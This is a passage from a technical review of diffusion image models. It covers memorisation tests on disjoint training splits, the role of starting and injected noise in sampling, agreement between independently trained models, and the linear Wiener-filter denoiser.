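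If the splits are random and equal in size, and swapping them would not have changed the output, then by symmetry the training split should contain the nearest image half the time. This holds for 10 images or 1,000, and for faces or bedrooms, so the comparison doesn't need adjusting in each case as a fixed threshold would. Experiments with disjoint splits need no extra control data, since each network's training set can serve as the other's control. For faces of 64×64 pixels, Wang and colleagues found a clear difference between the splits with up to 1,000 training images and no statistical difference above 3,000.

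Averages can still obscure rare copies. If 1 per cent of outputs are copies and the rest are unaffected by the choice of split, the nearest image is in the training split 50.5 per cent of the time. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, too large to detect the 0.5-point excess over 50 per cent. About 40,000 outputs would be needed for the excess to reach two standard errors. Examining the smallest distances is more sensitive, because copies would form a cluster there that is absent from the control split.

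The control split must also exclude anything the model might have copied, because a near-duplicate there would make a copy look like a new image. Repeated people cause a similar problem in CelebA. If a celebrity appears in both halves, a network could reproduce that person's face in an image that is about equally close to photographs in each half. The test would then show that the network had not copied a particular photograph, but not that it had generated a new person.

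Garnier-Brun and colleagues similarly say a model is biased towards its training data when its samples are more similar to that data than fresh samples from the true source would be. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the full distribution of nearest-neighbour distances for generated samples with the distribution expected without bias. This requires knowing what unbiased samples look like, which is possible for artificial data. For photographs, they use a second model trained on separate images as the reference. A yes-or-no rule may not be enough to detect this bias. In their face models, the one-third rule flagged fewer than one output in a thousand on average, even though the outputs were already becoming more similar to each model's own training set.

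Another test compares the denoisers directly. It gives two networks the same noisy photographs and measures the cosine distance between their outputs. Some of the photographs come from one network's training set, and the rest come from neither network's. If the networks have learned nothing specific to their own training images, the distance should be the same for both kinds of photograph. A larger distance on the training photographs is evidence of memorisation. The test can detect this at particular noise levels without generating any images.

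### Copies that pixel distances miss

Cosine similarity, squared error and the one-third rule all compare each pixel with the pixel in the same position, so even a slight shift can hide a copy. If a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is moved one pixel to the right, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. The squared error is then as large as it can be, and the centred cosine similarity is close to −1. Photographs are smoother, but the same problem arises in their hair, edges and textures. Pixel measures can also understate agreement between two networks that draw the same face in slightly different positions.

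Mirrored images cause a similar problem. Developers often add mirrored versions of the training photographs, and a network may then copy a version that is not in the original set. Gu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models without mirrored images to avoid ambiguity about what counts as memorisation.

Partial copying is even harder to detect. Suppose a fraction p of an output exactly matches one training image, and the rest differs from it as much as two unrelated images differ. The squared error falls by the fraction p, so the distance is √(1 − p) times the usual distance between unrelated images. Copying a quarter of an image reduces the distance by only 13 per cent. If the second-nearest image is at the usual distance, the one-third rule flags the output only when p is above 8/9.

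Somepalli and colleagues looked for copied content with image-retrieval methods, which can match images by learned descriptions instead of individual pixels. These descriptions can stay similar despite shifts and small edits, but a description of the whole picture may miss a small copied area. Searching patch by patch would find that area, but it would also return many false matches between patches of plain wall or smooth skin. Counting the matches in a control split of images not used in training shows how many to expect by chance.

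## Which noise must be shared, and when in sampling do the models part?

Kadkhodaie and colleagues gave their two face networks the same starting noise and the same fresh noise, which their sampler adds at every step. Later tests showed that the added noise largely determines which face appears, while the starting noise has little effect. A deterministic sampler adds no noise, so the starting noise alone determines which face a given network produces. Both results follow from how each sampler treats the noise already in the image.

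### How the sampler replaces its noise

The sampler comes from Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*. It has two settings. The step size h is the fraction of the denoiser's correction that each step applies. The second setting, β, controls the injected noise: β = 1 means none, and smaller values mean more. For the faces, Kadkhodaie and colleagues chose h = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Sampling begins from Gaussian noise with σ = 1, centred on a mean image, and then repeats four operations:

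1. Denoise the current image x and compute the correction, f(x) − x.
2. Estimate the noise level from the size of the correction, as σ² = ‖f(x) − x‖²/d.
3. Add 1 per cent of the correction to the image.
4. Add fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel, with variance γ² = [(1 − βh)² − (1 − h)²] σ².

In the final version of the experiment, the sampler stops when the estimated σ falls below 0.05.

With these settings γ² is about 0.018σ². If the correction is accurate, the third operation removes about 2.0 per cent of the noise variance and the fourth adds back about 1.8 per cent, so new noise replaces about nine tenths of the variance removed. Karras and colleagues describe injected noise in general as replacing existing noise with new noise. The noise level falls by about 0.1 per cent per step, so it takes about 3,000 steps to fall from 1 to 0.05.

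An idealised calculation shows how fast the starting noise disappears. Suppose that the correction is pure noise, so that the denoiser's output is already the clean picture and the current image differs from it only by noise. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli make much the same assumption to derive the formula for γ. Each step then multiplies the old noise by 0.99, while the total noise level, including the new noise, is multiplied by 0.999. After k steps, the share of the noise variance that comes from the starting noise is

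(0.99 / 0.999)^(2k)

| Steps taken | Noise level σ | Share of the noise variance from the starting noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 16% |
| 250 | 0.78 | 1% |

After 250 steps the image is still very noisy, but almost none of that noise was there at the beginning.

Real corrections are not pure noise, because a denoiser finds faint structure in whatever it receives. Structure it finds in the starting noise can remain in the picture after the noise has gone. The calculation therefore shows how long the starting noise lasts as noise, but not how much of the finished face depends on it.

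### Sharing one kind of noise without the other

Emmerling and colleagues measured that dependence in 2026. They used the two published face networks, each trained on 100,000 images, and drew the starting noise and the injected noise separately, so that two runs could share one without the other. Each run had 250 steps, and they repeated every comparison 100 times.

The finished faces had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 when the runs shared their injected noise and 0.02 when they did not. Among runs with the same injected noise, the average was 0.93 when they also shared their starting noise and 0.89 when they did not. Changing the injected noise therefore lowered the similarity by about 0.9, compared with 0.04 for changing the starting noise.

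A single network run twice with different injected noise produces two unrelated faces. If Kadkhodaie and colleagues had shared only the starting noise in the original experiment, their two networks would also have produced unrelated faces, and it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the networks had learned different things.

The 250 steps can't all have been steps of 1 per cent with β = 0.1, since σ would only have fallen to 0.78. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli originally let the step size grow, so that step t applies the fraction

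h_t = h₀t / (1 + h₀(t − 1))

With h₀ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the starting noise supplies only about 3 per cent of the noise variance after 20 steps, compared with 70 per cent when the step size stays at 0.01. A growing step size would also explain why the half-finished images reached a similarity of nearly 1 within about 20 steps when Emmerling and colleagues gave the two networks different starting noise but the same injected noise.

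That early similarity is weak evidence that the networks behave alike, however, because both images are still mostly the same noise and would match even if the networks were going to produce different faces. The denoised versions of the half-finished images are more informative. When the injected noise differed, these were still very similar for about the first 50 steps, although the finished faces were not. Both runs were producing a blurred average face at that stage.

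Emmerling and colleagues then replaced one fifth of the injected noise at a time and kept the rest. Replacing the first or last fifth changed the finished face less than replacing a fifth from the middle. Noise from the first 50 steps fades as the starting noise does, and it is added while the denoiser is still returning something close to an average face. By the last 50 steps, the main features are already in place.

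Emmerling and colleagues used fifths of equal length to keep the size of the change constant, but equal numbers of steps do not inject equal amounts of noise. This is because γ is proportional to the remaining noise level and also depends on the step size. The last fifth may matter less partly because it contains so little noise to replace.

Two new networks, trained on separate sets of 500 butterfly photographs and sampled with a standard stochastic sampler, produced very similar butterflies when they shared injected noise. They made only 50 passes through their data, or 25,000 image presentations. They had probably not trained for long enough to memorise anything, which also fits with their agreement. In the face experiment, networks trained on 100 images copied them, and those trained on 1,000 still produced distorted versions of them after a million image presentations.

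The butterfly runs did not reproduce the pattern across the five sections. Replacing the first fifth of the noise was no longer comparatively harmless, and the denoised images from early steps were still very noisy. Emmerling and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets. The injected noise thus remained important with a different network, subject and sampler, but the earlier result about timing did not hold.

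### Why the starting noise decides everything in a deterministic sampler

Setting β = 1 in the formula gives γ = 0, which makes the sampler deterministic. Two networks can still agree, as those trained on separate bedroom photographs did. Zhang and colleagues also used deterministic samplers for their main comparisons of networks trained on the same data, but they add that stochastic samplers work too if the injected noise is the same. In a deterministic run, however, different starting noise normally leads to a different picture.

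The reason becomes clear when one follows the difference between two runs. Let x₁ and x₂ be the current images and Δ = x₁ − x₂. If both runs receive the same injected noise, it cancels when one update is subtracted from the other, apart from slight differences in its estimated strength. What remains is

new Δ = (1 − h)Δ + h[f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)]

The same equation holds without injected noise. In both cases, an initial difference shrinks by 1 per cent per step, and any difference between the two denoised pictures contributes to the difference at the next step.

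The two samplers differ in how fast the noise shrinks. In the deterministic sampler, the noise in each image shrinks by 1 per cent per step, as does the difference between the two images, so they still contain entirely different noise when the noise is low enough for a face to take shape. In the stochastic sampler, the noise level falls by only 0.1 per cent per step, so the difference becomes small relative to the noise long before that point. The two runs therefore have almost the same image when the face begins to take shape, although they began with different ones.

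If the runs receive different injected noise, each step adds a new random difference to Δ, so even two copies of the same network follow different trajectories.

*Unifying Diffusion Models' Latent Space, with Applications to CycleDiffusion and Guidance* (Wu and De la Torre, 2022) treats a trained diffusion model as a fixed function from noise to images. The input is the starting noise if the sampler is deterministic, and the starting noise plus all the noise injected during sampling if it is stochastic. A stochastic sampler that makes an 80×80 face in 250 steps therefore takes 251 noise images as input, or about 1.6 million numbers, of which the starting noise supplies 0.4 per cent.

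Wu and De la Torre used this to turn photographs of cats into pictures of dogs. They worked out a full sequence of noise from which a cat model would produce a given photograph, then gave the same sequence to a dog model. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) also defines its "seed consistency" over a whole noise sequence. It found that models trained independently on CIFAR-10 turned the same sequence into nearly indistinguishable images.

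*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports a result that seems to conflict with this, but it may not apply to samplers that inject noise during sampling. The test changed the random seed of Stable Diffusion 2.0 partway through a 40-step run. The change had no visible effect whether it came early, midway or late, and the starting noise controlled the content. The sampler was DDIM, which can inject noise but in its usual setting adds none. In that setting, the seed determines only the starting noise, so changing it later would not affect the image.

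In theory, as Karras and colleagues note, deterministic and stochastic samplers produce the same distribution of images but differ in which noise leads to which image. How strongly an image depends on its starting noise is therefore mainly a property of the sampler, so researchers cannot use it to judge what a network has learned.

### The three stages of sampling

Emmerling and colleagues explain why the middle of their runs is sensitive using the three stages that Biroli and colleagues described in 2024 for the exact minimiser. The sample is first undifferentiated noise, then settles into a kind of picture, and finally collapses onto a particular training image.

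Biroli and colleagues call the passage from the first stage to the second speciation. To locate it, they take data with two classes and find the direction in which the images vary most, which separates the classes. Let Λ be the variance along that direction. As long as the noise variance is much larger than Λ, the noise hides which class an image belongs to. Commitment comes when the two are about equal:

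σ² ≈ Λ

This rule holds exactly for the one-pixel training set of −1 and 1, which has a variance of 1. Small values begin to move apart when σ falls below 1.

To test when an image's class is decided, Biroli and colleagues stop a run partway, copy the half-finished image, and let the two copies continue with different injected noise. The copies end in the same class half the time if the class was still undecided when the run was stopped, and always if it was already decided. With trained networks and five sets of images, including handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and LSUN, the share of pairs ending in the same class rose from one half to one at about the predicted time.

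A collection of faces has no such division into two classes. The same reasoning suggests that sampling a face involves many smaller choices. Broad features such as lighting would settle first, and finer features, which account for less variance, would settle later, at lower noise.

The second transition, the collapse, follows from comparing volumes. When the number of dimensions d is large, noisy versions of a training image at noise level σ lie close to the surface of a ball of radius σ√d around that image. While σ is large, the balls around different training images overlap and together cover all the noisy images that the true source could produce. As σ falls, the balls shrink until they can no longer cover that region. Below that noise level, each noisy image belongs to one training image.

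For a simple source whose pixels vary independently with standard deviation s, setting the two volumes equal gives

σ = s / √(N^(2/d) − 1)

With 100,000 images of 6,400 pixels, the collapse comes at a σ of about 17 times s. If s is 0.25, that is σ = 4.2, which is before the face sampler starts. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly related, so real images fill much less space and the collapse comes later.

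To observe the collapse in trained networks, Biroli and colleagues had to use small training sets, with 200 images for LSUN and 2,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With more data, their networks could not reproduce the exact minimiser at low noise. In the third stage, therefore, the networks copy training images. The networks trained on 100,000 faces also settle on a particular picture near the end of a run, but it is not a training image. Emmerling and colleagues identify the last fifth of their runs with the third stage, but the two are alike only in timing.

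### Where two trajectories part

Kadkhodaie and colleagues give an example of mismatched faces in which the two runs diverged around the middle of sampling. They located the split by denoising the partly finished images at intervals to see where each run was heading, and they connect the example with the instabilities that Biroli and colleagues predict.

Small differences between the two models matter most in the middle of sampling, when they can change which face a run produces. Early on, both networks return a blurred average, and later noise overwrites most small differences. Near the end, the face is already set and each run is filling in its details.

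*Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) describes how sampling divides all possible noisy images, at every noise level, into regions according to where their trajectories end. Two networks that have learned nearly the same denoiser have nearly the same regions, but the borders don't coincide exactly. A noisy image that falls between one network's border and the other's will therefore end up in a different place depending on which network denoises it.

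In the one-pixel example, the resulting disagreement is rare but large. One model is the exact minimiser for −1 and 1, and the other is the exact minimiser for −0.99 and 1.01. The first has its border at 0 and the second at 0.01. Both sample deterministically from σ = 2, with starting values drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation 2. About 99.8 per cent of the starting values lead to results only 0.01 apart. The other 0.2 per cent fall between the borders, where the first model ends at 1 and the second at −0.99.

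Some differences between two networks do not move a border. According to *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026), a small error in the score affects a simple branching, to a first approximation, only through its component along one critical direction, because the process damps the other components. After the last branching, an error can shift the result only by a limited amount. A network's average error is therefore a poor guide to whether its samples will take the right branch. In experiments on pairs of clothing classes from Fashion-MNIST, small networks failed to separate the classes at all, even though their overall error was small.

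Real branchings are also less symmetrical than the one-pixel example. Mirafzali and Marinescu point out that a path splits symmetrically only when the two groups of images have equal weight. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* found that, for the clothing classes, the original path continues and a second one appears beside it. The split was symmetrical only after the data were made symmetrical.

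Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not say how often their networks diverge, but the averages reported by Emmerling and colleagues allow a rough upper limit. Faces made with different injected noise have an average similarity of 0.02. If diverging pairs are equally dissimilar, and matching pairs score at most 1, an overall average of 0.93 means that at most about 7 per cent of pairs diverge. The true share is lower if matching pairs score below 1, as they surely do.

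### Starting from a real face

Emmerling and colleagues also started runs partway through sampling, from a training photograph mixed with noise in varying proportions, and kept the injected noise fixed. As the photograph's share of the mixture increased, the result changed from a face resembling the one pure noise would have given to something close to the photograph. The average followed an S-shaped curve, but individual runs switched at quite different proportions, so the point at which a face becomes fixed varies from case to case.

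Pavlova and Wei used the same kind of start in their test of two networks, each trained on 100,000 faces, which moved images in directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.55 at σ = 0.001. As denoising went on, the two images moved closer together if they started from high noise but drifted apart if they started from low noise.

For networks trained on 1,000 images or fewer, the similarity of the directions fell towards zero at σ = 0.01 and below, as expected if each network pulls the image towards its own training photographs. At σ = 0.2 and above, even these networks moved the images in similar directions, so networks that copy their training images diverge only after the coarse stages of sampling.

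The corrections at this noise level have a similarity of only 0.55, but they are far too small for the difference between them to be visible. Noise with σ = 0.001 moves an 80×80 image by a distance of about 0.08. If both corrections have that length, they differ by about 0.076, or roughly 0.001 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image.

Training also gives such noise little weight. If every σ between 0 and 1 was equally likely, only one training example in a thousand had σ below 0.001. A network that removed no noise would have a squared error of 0.0064 per image at σ = 0.001 and 1,600 at σ = 0.5, so removing the faintest noise barely reduces the training loss. Karras and colleagues concentrate training on intermediate levels because they consider detecting very faint noise "both difficult and irrelevant".

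But low weight in training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pavlova and Wei also trained networks to output the score directly. As they write it, that objective multiplies the squared denoising error by σ⁻⁴, which gives low noise an enormous weight. These networks still drifted apart, though less than the ordinary denoisers did.

The disagreement also matters more for the learned distribution than for the pictures. If the corrections are as long as the noise, the squared difference between two of them is 2(1 − cos)σ²d, where cos is their cosine similarity. At least one of the two networks must be at least half as far from the best denoiser as the two are from each other. The bound on the distance between a model's distribution and the true one weights squared error by σ⁻³, so a given cosine adds the same amount to the bound for every halving of σ, however small the noise. The claim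 that both networks have learned nearly the same score therefore holds at the noise levels that shape a visible face but fails at the lowest ones.

One would also look for memorised images at low noise. In Pavlova and Wei's repeated-denoising test, the network trained on 10 faces kept turning disturbed images back into those faces.

With 100,000 training images, the network brought disturbed faces back towards the originals whether or not it had trained on them, and the two denoised versions were much further apart. Pavlova and Wei suggest that this network has a continuous range of stable faces instead of separate points, but the test supports that idea only weakly. Any denoiser that does not copy will return somewhat different pictures when different noise is added to the same face, because the noise hides different details each time. The larger distance is good evidence that the network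 does not pull faces back to individual training photographs, but the distance would be much the same if the network had no stable faces at all.

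## How general is the agreement, and how much data does it need?

Different models trained on the same images can agree under shared noise, and so can models trained on disjoint splits. Agreement between models with the same training set is easier to obtain and shows less. Let G(S, w) be the image that a model makes from some fixed noise, where S is its training set and w stands for everything else that varies between training runs, such as the random initial weights. For two models of the same design,

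same training set: E‖G(S, w₁) − G(S, w₂)‖² = 2A

independent training sets: E‖G(S₁, w₁) − G(S₂, w₂)‖² = 2A + 2B

A is the average variance between runs on one training set. B is the variance due to the choice of training set, after averaging over runs. If two networks are trained on the same hundred photographs and copy them, A can be close to zero while B is large. We can therefore only tell that the choice of images no longer affects the output by comparing networks trained on different splits.

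### Different models trained on the same images

Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to Song and colleagues, who noted in 2021 that different diffusion models should pair a given image with the same noise, but they consider the Song group's early tests preliminary. In 2023, *The Journey, Not the Destination* reported "seed consistency" between independently trained CIFAR-10 models.

*The Journey, Not the Destination* also used this agreement to search for the training images responsible for a generated picture. It removed the most likely candidates from the training set, trained a new model and gave it the original noise. A new model trained on the full set would have made nearly the same picture, so a large change suggested that the missing images were responsible. Across 60 pictures, removing the candidates had a significant effect. Models can therefore disagree when someone deliberately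 chooses how their training sets differ, rather than splitting the data at random.

Zhang and colleagues presented a much broader comparison at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They gave the same starting noises to seven CIFAR-10 models, six UNets and one transformer. Two of the seven made each image in a single step. One had learned to do so directly from the data, and the other by imitating a slower model. Some models needed stronger starting noise than others, so Zhang and colleagues multiplied the same noise by a constant to match.

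The lowest reproducibility score for any pair of models was 0.7, meaning that their images passed the similarity threshold for 70 per cent of the starting noises and failed it for the rest. By the pixel measure, the lowest score was 0.68. Most of the seven were models that their developers had released, so the result does not depend on one group's training runs.

In a wider comparison of 20 models, every pair scored above 0.6. Scores were higher between models of similar design and between student models trained to imitate similar teachers. High scores between these students are weak evidence of general agreement, because their agreement may come from their teachers. The set of seven contains one student but not its teacher.

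Zhang and colleagues also chose three noises that led to images of different classes and laid a flat grid of 100 by 100 points through them. At each point they recorded which of the three images the output most resembled. Three UNet models gave very similar maps, with the boundaries between images in roughly the same places. This agreement extended to many grid points that a sampler would almost never draw. The average of three independent noises, for example, has only about 58 per cent of the usual strength.

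On subsets of CIFAR-10, agreement was high when the training set size N was smallest, fell at intermediate sizes and rose again at large ones. The models copied when N was small and made new images when it was large, so the high agreement at the two ends has different causes. One would expect the dip between them if the networks can no longer reproduce the exact minimiser, but what they learn instead still depends on accidents of training. Differences in network size can deepen the dip, because a large network may still be copying at a value of N where a small one has stopped.

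Disjoint splits give a curve without the early peak, because networks that copy separate sets of images cannot agree.

### Labels, missing pixels and partial retraining

A class-conditional model receives a label, such as "plane", along with the noise. Zhang and colleagues compared three such models on CIFAR-10 and found that they produced similar pictures from the same noise and label. Five models trained on ImageNet also agreed, but Zhang and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, so the scores are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10. When the researchers kept the noise and changed the label, the object changed but simple features such as colour often stayed similar.

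Another experiment compared models that use labels with models that do not. From each noise sample, the model with labels generated ten images, one per class, and the image from the model without labels usually resembled one of them. This test is more lenient than comparing single images, because a match is more likely to occur by chance when there are ten candidates.

Agreement was weaker for inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of an image. Zhang and colleagues hid a square in the centre of CIFAR-10 images and had several models complete them. UNets agreed well with other UNets, and transformers with other transformers, but scores were notably lower between a UNet and a transformer. These mixed pairs scored above 0.5 on one image but below 0.3 on another, even though the square covered only a quarter of the picture. Agreement fell further when the square covered 61 per cent.

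This is probably because the sampler needs the denoiser's derivative as well as its output. At each step, it compares the denoised image with the known pixels and adjusts the noisy image to reduce the mismatch. It finds the adjustment using the derivative, which describes how the output changes when the input does. Two functions can have almost the same values but very different derivatives. For instance, x and x + 0.01 sin(100x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between 0 and 2.

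Ordinary sampling uses only the denoiser's output, so a UNet and a transformer can produce matching images even if their derivatives differ. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that the known pixels push the noisy image away from anything the network was trained on. They leave testing these explanations to future work.

In their last experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, then retrained only its attention layers on subsets of CIFAR-10. Attention layers let distant parts of an image influence one another. On small subsets, the retrained network copied less than a network trained from scratch on the same images, so the two agreed less. On large subsets, retraining only part of the network made little difference.

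The CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 models also made very similar pictures from the same noise, although the two datasets do not overlap. Models can therefore produce similar pictures without training on images from the same collection. A model trained on a different collection would be a useful baseline for judging how much of the agreement between models trained on separate splits of one dataset is specific to that dataset.

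### Are the Stable Diffusion releases independent?

The evidence from large text-to-image models is much weaker. *The Journey, Not the Destination* compared several releases of Stable Diffusion and found that their images were more alike with shared noise than with independent noise. But these releases were not trained independently. Zhang and colleagues explain that the developers continued training version 1-1 to make version 1-2, and then continued from version 1-2 to make both 1-3 and 1-4. Each later model therefore started with an earlier model's way of turning noise into images.

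Zhang and colleagues measured the agreement between these four versions using 1,000 starting noises and a single prompt for an astronaut on a horse. Versions 1-3 and 1-4, which shared a training subset as well as an ancestor, scored 0.63. The scores among versions 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3 were below 0.21, even with the lower threshold of 0.4. With different noise the scores were close to zero, so the shared prompt does not explain the agreement. Some outputs of versions 1-3 and 1-4 were mirror images of each other, which may have counted as mismatches.

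Zhang and colleagues consider the lower scores consistent with the cross-split results of Kadkhodaie and colleagues. That reading is hard to accept. The versions had inherited weights and overlapping training data, which should have made agreement more likely, yet more than three quarters of the pairs among versions 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3 did not match. A proper test would be to train two text-to-image models from scratch on disjoint splits.

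### Why other image generators usually disagree

Two older kinds of generator turn a random vector z into an image in one pass. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, then generates new images from random codes. Zhang and colleagues tested two GANs on CIFAR-10 and two VAEs on handwritten digits, and found that neither kind agreed the way diffusion models do. They took this as a sign that the GANs and VAEs had not captured the data distribution.

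Wang and colleagues give a better explanation, which applies even to perfect models. Suppose a generator G turns Gaussian noise z into exactly the right distribution of images. Rotating the noise by a matrix Q first doesn't change the noise's distribution, so G(Qz) produces the same distribution of images as G(z), but a particular z now produces a different image.

A GAN's training loss depends only on the images, so it does not favour one rotation of z over another. If the generator begins by multiplying z by a weight matrix W, it can absorb a rotation Q by replacing W with WQ. Two training runs can therefore end with different rotations, in which case the same z gives unrelated pictures.

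In one dimension, the equivalent of a rotation is a change of sign. The generators G(z) = z and G(z) = −z both produce a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, but they give opposite outputs for every z.

Diffusion models also start from Gaussian noise, but their training leaves no such freedom. The distribution of clean images determines the density of noisy images at every noise level. That density determines the score, and the score determines the path of a deterministic sampler. For the same bell curve, the score at noise level σ must be −y/(1 + σ²), and a sampler that starts from y at that level ends at y/√(1 + σ²). A model that ended at −y/√(1 + σ²) would produce the same bell curve, but it would not have the correct score.

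Two diffusion models that have both learned the true score must generate the same samples from the same noise. This does not explain why networks trained on disjoint splits learn nearly the same score. Each split has its own exact score, and a network that learned it would reproduce its training examples.

The rotation argument also means that disagreement between two GANs is not evidence of poor learning. Campagne (2025), in *Galaxy Imaging with Generative Models*, trained a GAN, a diffusion model and a normalising flow (a reversible network that turns noise into images) on 100,000 pictures of galaxies. All three produced galaxies with much the same distributions of concentration, asymmetry and smoothness as real ones. A GAN can pass this kind of test however its noise space is rotated.

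Researchers can sometimes undo the rotation. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that described the noise of several face GANs using the directions each generator responds to most strongly. These directions had fairly consistent effects across GANs, such as turning the head. Zhang and colleagues mention an exception among VAEs, where extra assumptions about the codes make them unique.

### Disjoint splits of other kinds of image

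Wang and colleagues ran the cross-split test on the widest range of images. They trained UNets on human faces, animal faces, churches, bedrooms, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 32×32 or 64×64 pixels. On some of these datasets they also trained diffusion transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them. The splits ranged from 300 to 30,000 images, and every network trained for 50,000 steps. They then used a deterministic sampler to generate images from both networks in a pair, starting from the same noise.

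With 30,000 faces of 32×32 pixels in each split, the outputs looked alike across splits and across the two architectures, a UNet and a transformer. They were closer to each other than to the nearest training images. Since the agreement holds across both architectures, it can't come from a quirk of one of them.

On 64×64-pixel images of faces, agreement improved as the splits grew, and the transformers agreed more closely than the UNets at every split size. Wang and colleagues measured agreement by squared pixel error, which also falls when images are blurrier, so the closer agreement does not show that transformers generalise better.

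Campagne extended the test to astronomy, drawing on a collection of about 300,000 greyscale images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, each 64×64 pixels and cropped around a single galaxy. Campagne trained pairs of 7.6-million-parameter UNets, the architecture used by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, on disjoint subsets and gave both networks in each pair the same 1,000 noise samples. With 100 training images per network, the similarities between outputs and their closest training images clustered near 1, a sign of copying. With larger training sets, the networks began to generate new galaxies, as networks trained on faces had done with new faces.

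The denoising errors also changed with the size of the training set. Given a galaxy it had not seen, the network trained on 100 images produced an output with a PSNR of about 27 decibels, even when the input was almost free of noise. The network itself had introduced this error, which was typically about 4.5 per cent of the brightness range. The network trained on 100,000 images denoised the new galaxy about as well as one from its training set.

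Every image has a bright object in the middle of a dark background, and as with faces, this shared layout can raise the cosine similarity between unrelated pictures.

All these experiments used still images, and agreement on faces or galaxies does not show that diffusion models for video or proteins would agree too. The test would need a different form for language models that write one word or word fragment at a time because, as Wang and colleagues note, such models make a new random choice at each step instead of transforming one starting noise.

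### How many images are enough?

Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied the effect of image size by training UNets at four resolutions. They enlarged the network along with the image, so the number of parameters grew about as fast as the number of pixels. The last column of the table shows the number of parameters divided by the number of pixels per image, which is the number of images that together contain as many pixel values as the network has parameters.

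| Image size | Stages in each direction | Parameters | Images with as many pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 1 | 360,000 | 900 |
| 40×40 | 2 | 1.8 million | about 1,100 |
| 80×80 | 3 | 7.6 million | about 1,200 |
| 160×160 | 4 | 31 million | about 1,200 |

Networks trained on larger images needed more training images to reduce the gap between training and test error, measured in decibels, to a given level. By a crude count, the networks could store roughly the same number of images at each resolution, so storage capacity alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

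However, the number of training images needed did not grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Going from 80×80 to 160×160 pixels took far fewer extra images than going from 40×40 to 80×80. Kadkhodaie and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that fine details take less data to learn once the coarse content is known. For example, the pixels around an eye are much easier to predict once the eye's position is known.

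These curves describe single networks, so they show when a network stops doing better on its own training images, but not when two networks begin to generate the same image. Image size and network size changed together, so the curves also cannot separate their effects.

The other experiments used different criteria, and their thresholds differ widely.

| Experiment | Criterion | Size at which it failed | Size at which it succeeded |
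|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, faces, 64×64 | Outputs no closer to the training split than to a control split | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Kadkhodaie and colleagues, faces, 80×80 | Two networks make nearly identical faces | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, from scratch | Outputs resemble those of a model trained on the full dataset | 16,384 | 50,000 (the full dataset) |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, after training on CIFAR-100 | Outputs resemble those of a model trained on the full dataset | – | 4,096 |

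In Wang and colleagues' experiments on faces, agreement between the two splits kept improving up to 30,000 images, well beyond the dataset size at which copying was no longer detectable. Close agreement therefore takes more data than avoiding detectable copying. A network trained on 3,000 faces may reproduce none of them but still generate a noticeably different picture, from the same noise, than a network trained on 3,000 others.

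Even for agreement alone, the amount of data needed depends on how closely the outputs must match. Suppose the squared difference between two models' outputs is inversely proportional to the number of training images, the rate Wang and colleagues derive for linear denoisers with plenty of data. Agreement would then increase gradually, with no natural threshold. Raising the correlation between the outputs from 0.90 to 0.95 would take twice as many images, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 would take ten times as many.

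The amount of data needed also depends on the network. A network with more parameters can memorise larger training sets, so it needs more data before it generalises. Pretraining can reduce the amount needed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a network first trained on CIFAR-100 needed only 4,096 new images to come close to the target, while a network trained from scratch failed to do so with four times as many.

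Simpler images do not clearly need less data. Campagne found that galaxy images could be compressed about 50 per cent further than faces or bedrooms, yet concluded that training sets well below 100,000 images caused difficulties for all three kinds of generator. The comparison does not isolate the effect of simplicity, because the galaxy networks trained for 100 passes through their data and the face networks for 1,000.

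Campagne also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the training set should contain at least about 100 pixel values for every parameter in the network. Networks can agree with less data than that. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained their smaller network on 10,000 faces of 40×40 pixels, the training set had fewer than 25 pixel values per parameter, and the two networks still made nearly identical faces.

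The amount of data needed varies even within a single image. As Wang and colleagues increased the size of the splits, the two networks agreed on broad features, such as the overall pattern of light and dark, before they agreed on fine detail.

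## How much of the agreement follows from the mean and covariance of the data?

Two random halves of a photograph collection share no images, but they have almost the same average image and almost the same covariance, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Wang and colleagues argue that these shared statistics predict much of the agreement between networks trained on disjoint splits. They start with a denoiser simple enough to have an exact formula, then check how far real networks differ from it.

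### A denoiser that uses only the mean and covariance

A linear denoiser multiplies the noisy image by a matrix and adds a fixed image, with a different matrix and fixed image for each noise level:

f(y) = Wy + b

Let μ be the mean of the training images, Σ their covariance and I the identity matrix. The choice of W and b with the smallest squared error gives

f(y) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

This formula, which engineers call the Wiener filter, is easiest to understand one principal component at a time. The principal components of a dataset are perpendicular directions in the space of all images, chosen so that the data's positions along different components are uncorrelated. In photographs, the components with the most variance are broad patterns of light and dark, and those with the least are fine texture.

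Suppose a clean image lies a distance c from the mean along a component with variance λ. Noise changes c to c + σz, and the denoiser multiplies the result by some factor a. The expected squared error is

(1 − a)²λ + a²σ²

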